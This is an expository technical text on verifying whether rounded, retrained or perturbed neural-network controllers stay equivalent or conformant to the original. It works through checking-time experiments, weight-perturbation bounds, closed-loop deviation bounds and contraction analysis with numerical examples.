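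Depth has a similar effect. Within each piece, the second layer is again linear in the inputs and can add 500 new lines, so each layer multiplies the limit by 125,251. The limit is about 3 × 10²⁵ for five layers of 500 neurons, but only about 3.1 million for a single layer of 2,500. A trained network may have far fewer pieces than these limits allow, and many of its lines may lie outside the region of interest. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the limit grows as a power of the width, not exponentially.

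### The rocket size experiment

Habeeb and colleagues measured how network size affects checking time, using rocket controllers with two inputs, one output and five hidden layers of equal width. Each hidden layer had 5, 10, 50, 100 or 500 neurons. They kept L at 1 and varied ε, using the same region, tool and laptop as for the five main controllers.

For two controllers of equal width, we can calculate the size of the merged network from its construction:

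| Neurons per layer | Hidden neurons in both controllers | Neurons in the merged network, without inputs | Weights and biases in both controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 66 | 282 |
| 10 | 100 | 116 | 962 |
| 50 | 500 | 516 | 20,802 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,016 | 81,602 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 5,016 | 2,008,002 |

The merged network always has 16 neurons in addition to the hidden ones. Two are the controllers' output neurons, and the other 14 are helper neurons that calculate the distances and carry δ to the end. Only six of the helpers can receive a negative value. These six form three pairs with opposite inputs, such as a − b and b − a, so they multiply the number of cases by at most eight. Merging also doubles the number of inputs from two to four, which can add far more cases.

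Proving conformance took longer as the number of neurons in the merged network increased. Refuting it took very little time, and network size did not significantly affect that time.

We expect proofs to take longer in larger networks because there may be more cases and each case requires more arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues calculate that a search ending in P cases takes 2P − 2 steps from one split to the next, then checks all P cases. Making every hidden layer ten times as wide gives the first one ten times as many incoming weights and each later one 100 times as many, so the steps require more computation even if P does not change.

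The experiment cannot separate these effects. Habeeb and colleagues trained each controller individually, so a wider one may also have a steeper thrust function or a different share of unstable neurons. The largest output difference also varies from pair to pair, so the same ε is easy to prove for one pair and hard for another. Proofs took longer for larger networks, but the experiment, with only five widths, is not a good basis for predicting the time for a network ten times as wide.

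To measure how size alone affects checking time, an engineer could take one pair of controllers, replace every hidden neuron with two identical copies and halve the outgoing weights. The controllers would compute the same functions as before, and the two copies of a neuron would always be on or off together. Any increase in checking time would come from the additional neurons, not from a change in behaviour.

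### Region, tolerance and similarity

The same pair of networks can be easy or hard to check, depending on the region. The small network from the first section has no unstable neurons in one region and two in a larger one. Teuber and colleagues found that path enumeration generally gets slower as the region grows, because it must split more often. Running times are hard to interpret without knowing the region.

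Tools that cut up the region are especially sensitive to the number of inputs. If we divide each input's range into ten parts, we get 100 boxes for two inputs, 10,000 for four, and 10⁶⁴ for 64. Good tools cut only where necessary, but more inputs also slow down other parts of the calculation, such as NNEquiv's linear programs.

The tolerance affects checking time most when it is close to the largest actual difference between the networks. In the previous section, we compared the small network with its noisy copy on inputs from 0 to 1. Their outputs differed by at most about 0.97, but the layer-by-layer calculation could only prove a bound of 1.34. A tolerance of 1.5 therefore passes immediately. A tolerance of 1.0 also holds, but proving it requires splitting the problem into cases. With larger networks, the layer-by-layer bound can be much further from the true maximum, and proving a tolerance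 between the two may take very many splits.

This may also be why MILPEquiv timed out on three of the four collision-avoidance pairs at a tolerance of 0.05. For the fourth pair, Teuber and colleagues found that the networks were not equivalent within a tolerance of 0.005, so more time would not have produced a proof.

A false claim is also harder to refute when its tolerance is close to the maximum difference. The one-neuron controllers from the section on exact checks differ by at most 0.2 on a shared input between 0 and 1. Their difference exceeds 0.1 on about half of this interval, so a few random samples will probably refute a claimed tolerance of 0.1. The difference exceeds 0.19 only for inputs above 0.9, and 0.199 only for inputs above 0.99.

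Depth adds to the time because errors from coarse enclosures build up and make more neurons look unstable. Teuber and colleagues call the resulting unnecessary splits "ghost splits" and point out that a tool cannot easily distinguish them from real ones. Only the first neuron that looks unstable is certain to be unstable, because no approximation comes before it.

Similar weights help some methods much more than others. Teuber and colleagues ran the differential tool ReluDiff on changed collision-avoidance networks. It quickly verified those whose weights had been shortened from 32 to 16 bits, which changed the weights by about 0.00009 on average. Retraining had changed the weights of other networks by about 0.48 on average, and on these ReluDiff was significantly slower than NNEquiv for tolerances of 5 or less and timed out for smaller ones. The retrained networks had the same number of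 neurons as the originals, so the difference in speed wasn't due to size. Path enumeration doesn't benefit from similarity like this, and almost identical neurons can create extra work for it.

### Proof and refutation

A tool can stop as soon as it finds one violation, but a proof has to cover every case. If 1% of a million cases contain a violation, a tool that checks them in random order needs about 100 attempts on average to find one. With 100 million cases and the same share of violations, it still needs about 100, but a proof would take 100 times as long. This may be why the size of the rocket controllers had so little effect on the time needed to refute conformance. If only one case contains a violation, however, the tool has to check half of the cases on average.

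The same pattern appears in the tests of NNEquiv by Teuber and colleagues. Proofs took between 13 seconds and almost 12 minutes, while finding a counterexample in a region of the same size took 2.7 seconds on average. This comparison favours refutation because each counterexample search began with a region around a known disagreement.

Refutation can be slow when a network has many inputs. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers. The task was to determine whether a network's decision could change if every pixel changed by up to 0.012. This involves only one network, but an equivalence check on a merged network is the same kind of problem. For ReLU networks without pooling layers, there were 2,500 cases with digit images and 2,500 with small colour photographs. The following figures count every case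 that at least one verifier in the group solved:

| Images | Verifiers | Refuted | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits | five on ordinary processors | 169 | 1,744 | 587 |
| digits | three on graphics processors | 128 | 2,180 | 192 |
| photographs | five on ordinary processors | 946 | 26 | 1,528 |
| photographs | three on graphics processors | 2,262 | 102 | 136 |

On the photographs, the verifiers that ran on graphics processors refuted 2,262 cases, while the other five refuted only 946. At least 1,316 of the undecided cases in the third row therefore had violations that those five missed. Each photograph has 3,072 input values, compared with four for a merged pair of rocket controllers, so refutation may not be as quick for controllers that read images as it was in the rocket experiment.

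König also found that the best verifiers complemented each other. In the 2022 competition for neural network verifiers, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many cases that the other did not. A timeout can therefore be due to the choice of tool as well as the size of the network. König ran every verifier with its default settings, as a typical user would, so careful tuning might have left fewer cases undecided.

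### Verified and deployed sizes

Researchers have mostly verified small controllers. In the 2023 competition for verifying closed loops with neural controllers, the networks generally had a few dozen neurons and at most six layers, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024). Habeeb and colleagues checked conformance for much larger networks, with up to 2,500 hidden neurons per controller. A conformance check is easier in one respect, because it analyses each controller on its own inputs and does not follow the plant over many steps.

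Some controllers in practical use are small enough for these methods. A network that must decide within microseconds or run on a cheap chip cannot be very large, and it often reads only a few sensor values. The methods begin to fall short with larger controllers. In 2025, Shamrai cited controllers with millions of weights as a reason for pruning. The widest rocket controllers have about one million weights each, so the experiments come close in size to some controllers that engineers want to deploy.

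However, the number of weights is a poor measure of how hard a controller is to check. The widest rocket controller has a million weights but only two inputs. A controller with the same number of weights that reads a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and a conformance check would double this to 301,056. Dividing a region with that many inputs one input at a time is infeasible. The earlier check of the image classifier VGG16 was feasible only because the region contained a single picture with slight changes in one corner.

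Exact methods cannot handle the largest networks. In a survey on safety guarantees for autonomous systems, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues note that these systems' visual perception networks can have billions of parameters. A network with one billion parameters has about a thousand times as many as the widest rocket controller. At 32 bits per weight, two such networks would fill all 8 GB of memory on the laptop used in the rocket experiments, leaving none for the check itself.

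Mitra and colleagues also mention the lack of formal specifications as an obstacle. Comparing a changed network with its original partly avoids this problem, but the engineer still has to specify which inputs to compare them on. For a camera, these would be all the images that could occur in a given state, in any weather and with any objects in view. Cai and colleagues explain that no one knows how to describe this set mathematically.

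They therefore replace the camera with a second neural network, which generates an image from the state of the system and a few numbers that represent the surroundings. Together, the generator and the controller form one network with few inputs. Previous work had made this feasible by using small greyscale images and simple feed-forward networks. Cai and colleagues analysed an emergency braking system with convolutional and transformer layers, and describe this as the first such analysis for a closed loop. The earlier method could not prove even one starting state of this system safe.

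An equivalence check could use the same approach by feeding the image from one generator to both the original and the changed controller. The joined network would then need only the generator's few inputs, however many pixels the image had. This would make the region easy to describe, but the verifier would have to analyse the generator as well as the two controllers. The proof would also cover only images the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

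## How the size of the weight change affects the provable tolerance

After rounding or retraining a controller, an engineer can subtract the old weights from the new ones to find the weight change p, which here means the largest amount by which any weight changed. Finding the smallest tolerance ε that holds for the two networks is harder. An engineer who has not yet chosen a rounding step has the reverse problem. The plant determines ε, and the engineer must find how large p can be.

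In the first problem, the proof covers one pair of networks. In the second, the new network doesn't exist yet, so the proof has to cover every network whose weights and biases all lie within p of the original's. Raising p can never lower the tolerance needed to cover them all, because it adds networks to the set and removes none. But a particular network chosen with p = 0.1 may still behave more like the original than another chosen with p = 0.01.

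### Searching for the smallest tolerance

A verifier such as nnenum only determines whether a given tolerance holds. An engineer can find the smallest tolerance that holds by bisection, running the verifier repeatedly and halving the range of possible values each time.

We can try this on the one-neuron controllers from the section on exact checks, ReLU(2x − 1) and ReLU(2.1x − 0.9), for which p is 0.1. If they share an input between 0 and 1, both outputs lie between 0 and 1.2, so the search can start with that range:

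| Check | Tolerance tried | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | unsat | 0 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | unsat | 0 to 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.15 | sat | 0.15 to 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.225 | unsat | 0.15 to 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.1875 | sat | 0.1875 to 0.225 |

The true value is 0.2. Five more checks would narrow the range to a width of about 0.001.

A "sat" answer can narrow the range faster because it comes with a counterexample. If the verifier returns x = 0.9 in the third check, where the outputs differ by 0.19, the lower end of the range rises to 0.19 instead of 0.15.

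The checks usually take longest when the tolerance is close to the true maximum, so with larger networks the search may end in a timeout. The true maximum then lies between the smallest tolerance the verifier could prove and the largest difference it found on a real input. Only the proven tolerance is safe to use in a proof, but a wide gap suggests that a better tool or more time could lower it.

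### From weight change to output change

Bisection gives a number for one pair of networks, but it doesn't give a formula that links ε to p. We can derive such a formula by applying norms to the difference formula from differential verification.

Let Wₖ and bₖ be the original's weights and biases in layer k, and aₖ the values that leave this layer. The changed network has weights Wₖ + Eₖ and biases bₖ + eₖ, and the values leaving its layer are a′ₖ. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so

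‖a′ₖ − aₖ‖ ≤ ‖Wₖ‖·‖a′ₖ₋₁ − aₖ₋₁‖ + ‖Eₖ‖·‖a′ₖ₋₁‖ + ‖eₖ‖.

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, and the other two are what layer k adds. Both networks start from the same input, so the first term is zero in layer 1. If we apply the inequality to one layer after another, up to the last layer n, we get

‖a′ₙ − aₙ‖ ≤ the sum over all layers k of ‖Wₙ‖ · ... · ‖Wₖ₊₁‖ · (‖Eₖ‖·‖a′ₖ₋₁‖ + ‖eₖ‖).

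Each layer contributes the size of its weight change, multiplied by the size of the signal entering it and by the norms of all later weight matrices, plus a similar term for the biases. To cover a region of inputs, we use the largest signal that any input in the region can produce.

Under the maximum norm, a matrix's norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. If no weight changes by more than p, the weight changes in a layer shift each neuron's input by at most p times the sum of the absolute values of the signals entering the layer.

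For the small network from the first section, with both inputs between 0 and 1 and p = 0.1, the signals entering the first layer add up to at most 2. Each hidden neuron therefore shifts by at most 0.2 from the weights and 0.1 from the bias. The outgoing weights are 3 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 4, so these shifts change the output by at most 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The changed hidden neurons output at most 1.2 and 2.2, so changes to the last layer's own weights and bias add at most 0.1 × 3.4 + 0.1 = 0.44. The total is 1.64. For the noisy copy in which every weight and bias is 0.1 higher, the layer-by-layer calculation gave 1.34, and the true maximum is about 0.97. The bound of 1.64 is looser, but it holds for every copy with p up to 0.1.

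The bound can become useless in large networks. Suppose each neuron has 500 incoming weights with an average size of 0.05. Every row sum is then 25, so with five such layers after the first, the bound multiplies a change in the first layer by 25⁵, or nearly ten million. In a real network, positive and negative weights partly cancel and many neurons may be off, but row sums don't reflect either effect.

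### Four equal layers

The bound is exact for some networks. One example has two inputs and four layers of two neurons each, and the last layer is the output. All weights are 0.5 and all biases are zero. If both inputs are 10, every neuron receives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, so both outputs are 10.

If we raise every weight by p and leave the biases alone, each layer multiplies its signal by 2(0.5 + p) = 1 + 2p instead of 1. After four layers, each output has risen by

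10((1 + 2p)⁴ − 1).

| p | Factor per layer | Output shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0002 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 1.002 | 0.080 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 10.7 |

The general bound gives the same values. For p = 0.1, the four layers contribute 2, 2.4, 2.88 and about 3.46, which add up to 10.7. Later layers contribute more because the signal entering them has already grown.

For small p, the shift is close to 80p, so it is nearly proportional to the weight change. It grows noticeably faster than p only when 2p is no longer small. From the first row to the last, p increases by a factor of 1,000 and the shift by a factor of about 1,340. The effect is stronger in deeper networks. With eight layers instead of four, a p of 0.1 would shift each output by 33.

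This network has only positive weights, and all the changes point in the same direction, so nothing cancels. If we add or subtract p at random instead, most of the effect usually disappears. Each output depends on 14 weights. For small p, changing one of the two weights that lead directly into the output shifts it by 10p, and changing any of the other 12 shifts it by 5p. With random signs, the standard deviation of the total shift is

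p·√(2 × 10² + 12 × 5²) ≈ 22p,

compared with 80p in the worst case. The gap widens in wider networks. If a neuron receives 500 signals of equal size, changes with the same sign add up to 500p times the signal, while random ones typically add up to about 22p times the signal. Rounding errors also tend to cancel, but a guarantee for every copy within p cannot rely on this.

### How much change a fixed tolerance allows

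For the four-layer network, we can solve the formula for p:

p = ((1 + ε/10)^(1/4) − 1)/2.

This is the largest p for which every copy stays within ε, as long as the biases don't change and both inputs lie between 0 and 10. It also determines how coarsely an engineer may round the weights. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, so the step can be up to 2p. If the format has to cover weights from −1 to 1, we get:

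| Tolerance ε | Largest p | Largest step | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0946 | 0.189 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.0120 | 0.0241 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.00124 | 0.00249 | 10 |

Making the tolerance ten times tighter requires about three more bits per weight. These figures are based on the worst combination of rounding errors, so a particular rounded network may meet the tolerance with fewer bits. The engineer can test this by rounding the network and checking the result.

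Most networks have no formula this simple, but bisection works for p as well. The engineer picks a p, computes a bound that covers every copy within p, and compares it with ε. If the bound is small enough, the next p can be larger. Each layer can also have its own p. If the later weights are large, small errors in the early layers matter more, so it makes sense to give the early layers more bits.

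The tolerance should come from the plant, so that an engineer doesn't have to guess it. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, 2025) takes this approach, modeling control as a game in which a "good Demon" chooses the control actions and a "bad Angel" introduces perturbations of limited size. A proof shows that the loop stays safe despite any perturbation within that limit. Automatic tools then use the limit to choose a fixed-point format for the network, possibly with different precision for different numbers. In automotive and aeronautics case studies, Teuber obtained efficient networks with safety guarantees that hold for unlimited time.

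### Certificates for every nearby copy

Earlier research on guarantees of this kind mostly concerned classifiers. Its motives included rounding and sabotage, since an attacker who can alter a few stored weights may be able to make a network misclassify chosen inputs. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) examines how far the weights can move before the network's decision on a given input might change. This distance is ε in the paper and p here.

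Suppose a network reads the inputs 1 and 2 through two weights of 1, so its only hidden neuron outputs 3. Score A is twice this value, or 6, and score B is always 3. If both incoming weights fall by p, the neuron outputs 3 − 3p. If the outgoing weight also falls by p, A still wins as long as

(2 − p)(3 − 3p) > 3,

which holds for p up to about 0.38. If only the incoming weights could change, the limit would be 0.5, and if only the outgoing weight could change, it would be 1. These separate limits are not safe together. With changes of 0.4 in both layers, each within its own limit, A falls to 2.88 and B wins.

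Weng and colleagues handle larger networks by placing one straight line above and one below each unstable ReLU. If only one layer's weights can change, these lines give lower and upper bounds on each score that are linear in those weights. A lower bound on the chosen class's lead over its rivals is then easy to calculate for a given p, and bisection finds the largest p for which this bound stays positive. The true limit may be larger because the lines only approximate the ReLUs.

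If several layers change, the weight changes multiply each other, as in the small example. Weng and colleagues then fall back on intervals. At each later layer with changed weights, they widen every neuron's interval on both sides by p times the sum of the largest signals that can enter the layer. This method is simple and sound but loses precision with each further layer.

They also use the certified distances to improve rounding. Their method chooses the rounding step and the rounded weights together, and keeps the weights in each layer from moving further than a threshold based on the certified distance. They report that the rounded networks generalized significantly better than those from methods that ignore sensitivity to weight changes. The certificates hold only for the inputs on which they were computed. A controller needs a guarantee for a whole region of states. Both the signals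 and the weights then vary, which widens the intervals further.

*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives a closed-form bound for classifiers. It follows the same reasoning as the bound derived above, but measures the change in one class's lead over another. Each layer contributes the product of its p, the sum of the signals entering it, and the norms of the later layers. The formula finds the largest possible signals by raising every weight by p, except first-layer weights on negative inputs, which it lowers by p.

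This is certain to give the largest signals only if the weights between hidden layers are not negative. Take a network with the single input 1, two neurons in the first hidden layer (both with weight 1) and one in the second (with weights 1 and −1). Its two output scores have weights 1 and 0, and both equal zero. With p = 0.1, the first score can exceed the second by 0.48 if the weight into the first layer's second neuron falls instead of rising, but the published formula allows at most 0.46. An engineer who wants a proof should instead use interval arithmetic to find the highest value each signal can reach in any copy, which gives a valid bound of 0.50 in this example.

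Tsai and colleagues also show that training can make a network less sensitive to weight changes. They trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits, adding one penalty based on their bound and another on large weights. They then altered the weights step by step to do as much damage as possible. The best network's accuracy, summed over all the sizes of weight change they tried, was about twice that of a normally trained one. Rounding the weights to 2 bits reduced accuracy only about a third as much in a network trained this way as in a normally trained one. These results are measurements, not proofs, and a controller trained this way might perform somewhat worse. But the approach is attractive if the designers know they will round the controller's weights later.

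### The perturbation experiment

Habeeb and colleagues tested how ε depends on p, using their hand-made network and its four noisy copies, each with a different amount of noise. With L = 1 and both inputs between 0 and 10, they checked for which values of ε each copy was conformant with the original. The ε required for conformance rose drastically with the amount of noise.

Some of this rise is expected. In the four-layer example above, the shift is nearly proportional to p, so a tenfold increase in p raises it at least tenfold. A steep rise in ε therefore doesn't show that errors grow sharply from layer to layer unless ε rises much faster than p.

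The experiment is also too small to tell us much about real controllers. The network is untrained and has at most 24 weights and biases, and there was only one copy for each amount of weight change. The result depends heavily on which random signs the changes get, so a single copy can be much closer to the original than a typical one. The widest rocket controllers have 500 neurons per layer, which gives errors far more opportunity to add up or cancel.

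Keeping L at 1 causes a further problem, because a steep network needs a large ε even if its weights don't change at all. We can see this in the four-layer example. Raising all weights from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the network's Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm from 1 to about 2.07. For inputs between 0 and 10, the smallest valid tolerances are:

| Weights of the two networks | p | ε with L = 1 | ε with L = 2.1 |
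|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | any positive value | any positive value |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 21.5 | any positive value |

The 1-norm adds the differences in both outputs, so the tolerance is twice the shift of 10.7. With L = 1, a changed copy and an identical copy can need the same ε, so distinguishing them requires a larger L.

This doesn't invalidate the trend that Habeeb and colleagues found. All four copies share one original, so the original's steepness can't explain why one copy needs a larger ε than another. If L = 1 had been far too small for the original, ε would have been large even for the smallest change and would have risen only slightly at first. But the copies' steepness also varies with p, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that variation from the effect of the difference on shared inputs.

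A more informative experiment would start from a trained controller, make many copies for each p, and use bisection to find the smallest ε for ε-equivalence, which doesn't involve L.

### Large changes without effect

In all these examples, the changed network is a slightly altered version of the original. After heavy retraining, p can be a very poor predictor of behaviour.

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their biases and all their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. If we swap the two hidden neurons of the small network this way, the first outgoing weight changes from 3 to −1, so p is 4 even though the outputs never differ. A layer with 500 neurons has 500! equivalent orders, a number with more than 1,100 digits.

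Rescaling has a similar effect. As shown in an earlier section, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weight out of it leaves the function unchanged. The same is true for a factor of 1,000. The first hidden neuron of the small network then has incoming weights of 1,000 and −1,000 and an outgoing weight of 0.003, and p is 999.

Rescaling also affects how much the output can change for a given p. For the input (2, 1), the first hidden neuron originally outputs 1, so raising its outgoing weight by 0.1 raises the network's output by 0.1. After rescaling, the neuron outputs 1,000, and the same change raises the network's output by 100. The two versions compute the same function before the weight change, so any valid rule for converting p into ε must also use the weights.

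Weights can also change without affecting the output if they belong to a neuron that is off throughout the region. When x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between 0 and 1, the input to the small network's second hidden neuron is at most −2. The output there would stay the same if we raised the neuron's bias by 2 or replaced its outgoing weight with any other number.

The same discrepancy appears in real networks. In the NNEquiv tests described earlier, retraining had changed the weights of collision-avoidance networks by about 0.48 on average, yet the tool proved a tolerance of 0.05 in its test regions. If a neuron has 50 incoming weights, changes of 0.48 add up to 24 per row of the weight matrix, so a bound based on norms could not have proved a tolerance close to 0.05.

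An engineer who suspects that neurons have changed places can try to match them before comparing weights, for example by pairing neurons that give similar outputs on sample inputs, and then undo any rescaling. This matters most for differential tools. Teuber and colleagues' VeryDiff bounds the difference between neurons in the same position, so this approach would help little when comparing the original with a reordered copy. Reordering neurons before the check is safe even if the matching is poor, because it doesn't change the network's function. There is no particular reason to expect retraining from the old weights to reorder neurons, but a new training run from random weights can put them in any order.

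### Small changes at a steep point

A small weight change can also have a large effect, especially where a controller switches quickly from one action to another. Consider a controller that reads a single number x and outputs

K(x) = 100·ReLU(x − 5) − 100·ReLU(x − 5.1).

The output is 0 up to x = 5, rises to 10 by x = 5.1, and then stays at 10. If we lower both biases by 0.01, this rise moves right by 0.01. The output is unchanged over most of the range, but it is 1 lower between x = 5.01 and x = 5.1. If we lower the biases by 0.1, the new controller still outputs 0 at x = 5.1, where the original outputs 10.

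The output is even more sensitive to the weights on x, because x multiplies any change in them. Lowering both weights from 1 to 0.99 reduces each neuron's input by about 0.05 near the switch. At x = 5.1, the output falls from 10 to 4.9, a drop of about half the controller's range.

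## From close controllers to close trajectories

(L, ε)-conformance limits how much two controllers' actions can differ at a single step. In a loop, each difference changes the next state, which changes the next action. For linear plants, Habeeb and colleagues derive a limit on how far apart the two trajectories can be after k steps.

### The deviation bound

Suppose two loops share the plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), start in the same state and have (L, ε)-conformant controllers. Let Δ(k) be the distance between their states after k steps. Their actions then differ by at most LΔ(k) + ε. The plant multiplies the difference in states by A and the difference in actions by B, so

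Δ(k+1) ≤ ‖A‖Δ(k) + ‖B‖(LΔ(k) + ε) = hΔ(k) + ‖B‖ε, where h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L.

Each step multiplies the existing difference by at most h and adds at most ‖B‖ε. Since Δ(0) is zero, the limit is ‖B‖ε after one step, ‖B‖ε(1 + h) after two and ‖B‖ε(1 + h + h²) after three. Adding up the series gives

Δ(k) ≤ ‖B‖ε(1 − hᵏ)/(1 − h),

or ‖B‖εk if h = 1. If h is below 1, the bound never exceeds ‖B‖ε/(1 − h), however long the loops run. If h is above 1, it grows exponentially.

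Habeeb and colleagues measure distances in the 1-norm. The corresponding norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. For the rocket plant, ‖A‖ is 1.001 and ‖B‖ is 0.1. In the earlier example, thrusts of 2 and 2.5 led to velocities 0.05 apart, which equals ‖B‖ε for ε = 0.5.

With L = 1 and ε = 2, the rocket plant has h = 1.101. The variant with 0.8 on the diagonal of A has h = 0.901. The bounds are:

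| Steps | Rocket plant | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| 9 | 2.73 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 1.31 |
| 36 | 61 | 1.97 |
| 100 | about 30,000 | 2.02 |

By step 36, the bound for the rocket plant exceeds 60, the whole range of positions. Any two states in the checked region are at most 60 + 40 = 100 apart, so the bound is uninformative from step 41 onwards. By step 1,500, when a rocket at a constant velocity of 40 would reach the ground, the bound is about 10⁶³. It grows exponentially for any L because ‖A‖ alone is above 1. For the variant, the bound levels off just above 2.02.

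The same derivation works for a nonlinear plant if we replace ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ with the plant's Lipschitz constants for the state and the action. If the loops start a distance Δ(0) apart, the bound grows by hᵏΔ(0).

### Measured deviations and the choice of L

Habeeb and colleagues ran the five main rocket controllers on both plants, starting each run at position 60 and velocity 40, and measured how far apart the states were after various numbers of steps. The measured deviation was always below the bound for L = 1 and ε = 2. The gap was smaller on the variant.

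The theorem guarantees this for any pair conformant with these values, so the measurements mainly show how loose the bound is. They also come from a single starting state, and other starting states could produce larger deviations.

Habeeb and colleagues based their preference for a small L on an experiment with the hand-made network and a copy whose weights and biases differed by 0.0001. The plant had ‖A‖ = 0.5 and ‖B‖ = 0.4.

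A small L isn't best for every pair. Take the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.4u(k), which has the same norms, and two identical controllers u = −3x on states from −10 to 10. The loops never separate at all, but the bounds after ten steps are:

| L | ε | h | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 | 0.54 | 50 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.9 | 104 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.3 | 341 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.7 | 0.11 |

The first three rows use the smallest valid ε, but any positive ε is valid in the last row. The states can be at most 20 apart, so only the last bound is useful, although it too exceeds 20 by step 20. Every valid pair of L and ε gives a valid bound, so an engineer can calculate several and use the smallest at each step.

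Habeeb and colleagues also evaluated the formula for a pair of collision-avoidance networks, using the norms of the two rocket plants. The networks have three inputs and nine outputs, but the plants have two state variables and one action, so they could not be run together in a loop. The results still show how the formula depends on L.

### Why the bound is loose

The bound uses the sizes of A, B and L but not their directions. A controller that pushes two states back together therefore counts the same as one that drives them apart.

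Consider the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with the controller u = −0.5x, and a changed copy that always outputs ε more. The original loop halves the state at every step, so the difference between the two loops follows

Δ(k+1) = 0.5Δ(k) + ε.

The difference between the two trajectories approaches 2ε but never reaches it. The bound uses ‖A‖ = 1, ‖B‖ = 1 and L = 0.5, so h is 1.5 and the bound after ten steps is about 113ε. It is much larger than the actual difference because it multiplies differences by 1 + 0.5 at each step, while the real loop multiplies them by 1 − 0.5.

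We can also construct an example for the rocket plant with the values in the table above. The original controller sets the thrust to v − 0.5p, where p is the position and v the velocity. This slows the rocket until its velocity is about half its height, and it then descends more and more slowly. The changed controller always adds 2 to the thrust. The pair is conformant with L = 1 and ε = 2, so h is again 1.101.

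| Steps | Bound | Actual deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.20 | 1.31 |
| 36 | 61 | 1.99 |
| 100 | about 30,000 | 2.10 |

The actual deviation never exceeds 4. But the original rocket approaches the ground, while the copy ends up hovering at a height of 4, where its thrust is zero. A small deviation therefore doesn't guarantee that the new controller completes the task.

### Testing whether a safety proof carries over

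Habeeb and colleagues propose using the deviation bound to transfer a safety proof. If the old loop is proven to stay at least α away from the unsafe states for k steps, and the bound at step k is below α, then the new loop is also safe for those k steps. The bound only increases, so the earlier steps need no separate check. The bound and α must use the same norm.

With α = 2.5, L = 1 and ε = 2, the rocket plant passes this test up to step 8, where the bound is 2.30, and fails at step 9, where it is 2.73. The variant passes at every step because its bound stays below 2.5.

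A guarantee that covers only eight steps is of little use for a landing, because the main danger is hitting the ground too fast at the end. The bound is proportional to ε, so a tighter tolerance extends the guarantee, but only slowly. For the guarantee to reach step 100, ε would have to be below about 0.00017, and for step 1,500 it would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁶³, far smaller than the rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic.

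A failed test does not show that the new loop is unsafe. The engineer can look for a tighter bound or verify the new loop again.

The test also requires both trajectories to stay in the region where the engineer checked conformance. The old loop's reachable set shows whether the old trajectories stay inside. If they stay inside and at least a distance β from the region's boundary, and the deviation bound is below β, the new trajectories stay inside too. Both loops start in the region, so conformance limits the distance between them after the first step. Because this distance is below β, the new loop is still in the region, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

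In the rocket experiments, β is zero at the start because position 60 and velocity 40 form a corner of the checked region. If the thrust is never negative, the velocity can't rise above 40, and the position can't rise above 60 while the rocket is moving down. But too much thrust can make the velocity negative, which takes the rocket out of the region. In the variant, the velocity after 20 steps is at most 40 × 0.8²⁰, or about 0.46, so a thrust above 3.7 would make it negative. The variant's guarantee "at every step" therefore holds only as long as both controllers reduce their thrust in time.

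### Loops that pull trajectories together

Contraction analysis uses the stabilising effect that the separate norms leave out. A loop is contracting if any two of its executions approach each other at a guaranteed rate. In discrete time, this means each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a factor q below 1.

Suppose the old loop is contracting, and the two loops are in the states x₁ and x₂. If we applied the old controller in both states, the next states would be at most qΔ(k) apart. In the state x₂, however, the new controller's action may differ from the old one's by up to ε, which moves the next state by at most ‖B‖ε. Therefore

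Δ(k+1) ≤ qΔ(k) + ‖B‖ε, and Δ(k) never exceeds ‖B‖ε/(1 − q).

This argument compares the two controllers only on the same input, so ε-equivalence is enough and L doesn't appear. For the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with u = −0.5x, q is 0.5 and the bound is 2ε, which the deviation approaches. An engineer needs to prove contraction only for the original loop, and can then reuse q for every later version of the controller.

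Whether a loop is contracting can depend on how we measure distance. For example, if two rockets with the thrust v − 0.5p have the same velocity and heights that differ by 1, the higher one brakes less, so after one step their states are 1.05 apart in the 1-norm. If we instead measure distance as the height difference plus the difference in the original controller's thrust, it shrinks by at least 0.025% per step. For ε = 2, this proves only that the heights stay within 800 of each other. If we multiply the height difference by 99 before adding, the distance shrinks by almost 0.05% per step, and the proven limit on the height difference falls to about 4.1, close to the true limit of 4.

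For nonlinear systems, the appropriate measure may vary from state to state. A matrix called a contraction metric describes it. Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control*, consider a learned controller that replaces a contracting one which is too slow to compute in real time. For loops that start in the same state and have no outside disturbance, their continuous-time bound is

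deviation ≤ (Kᵤε/r)·√χ.

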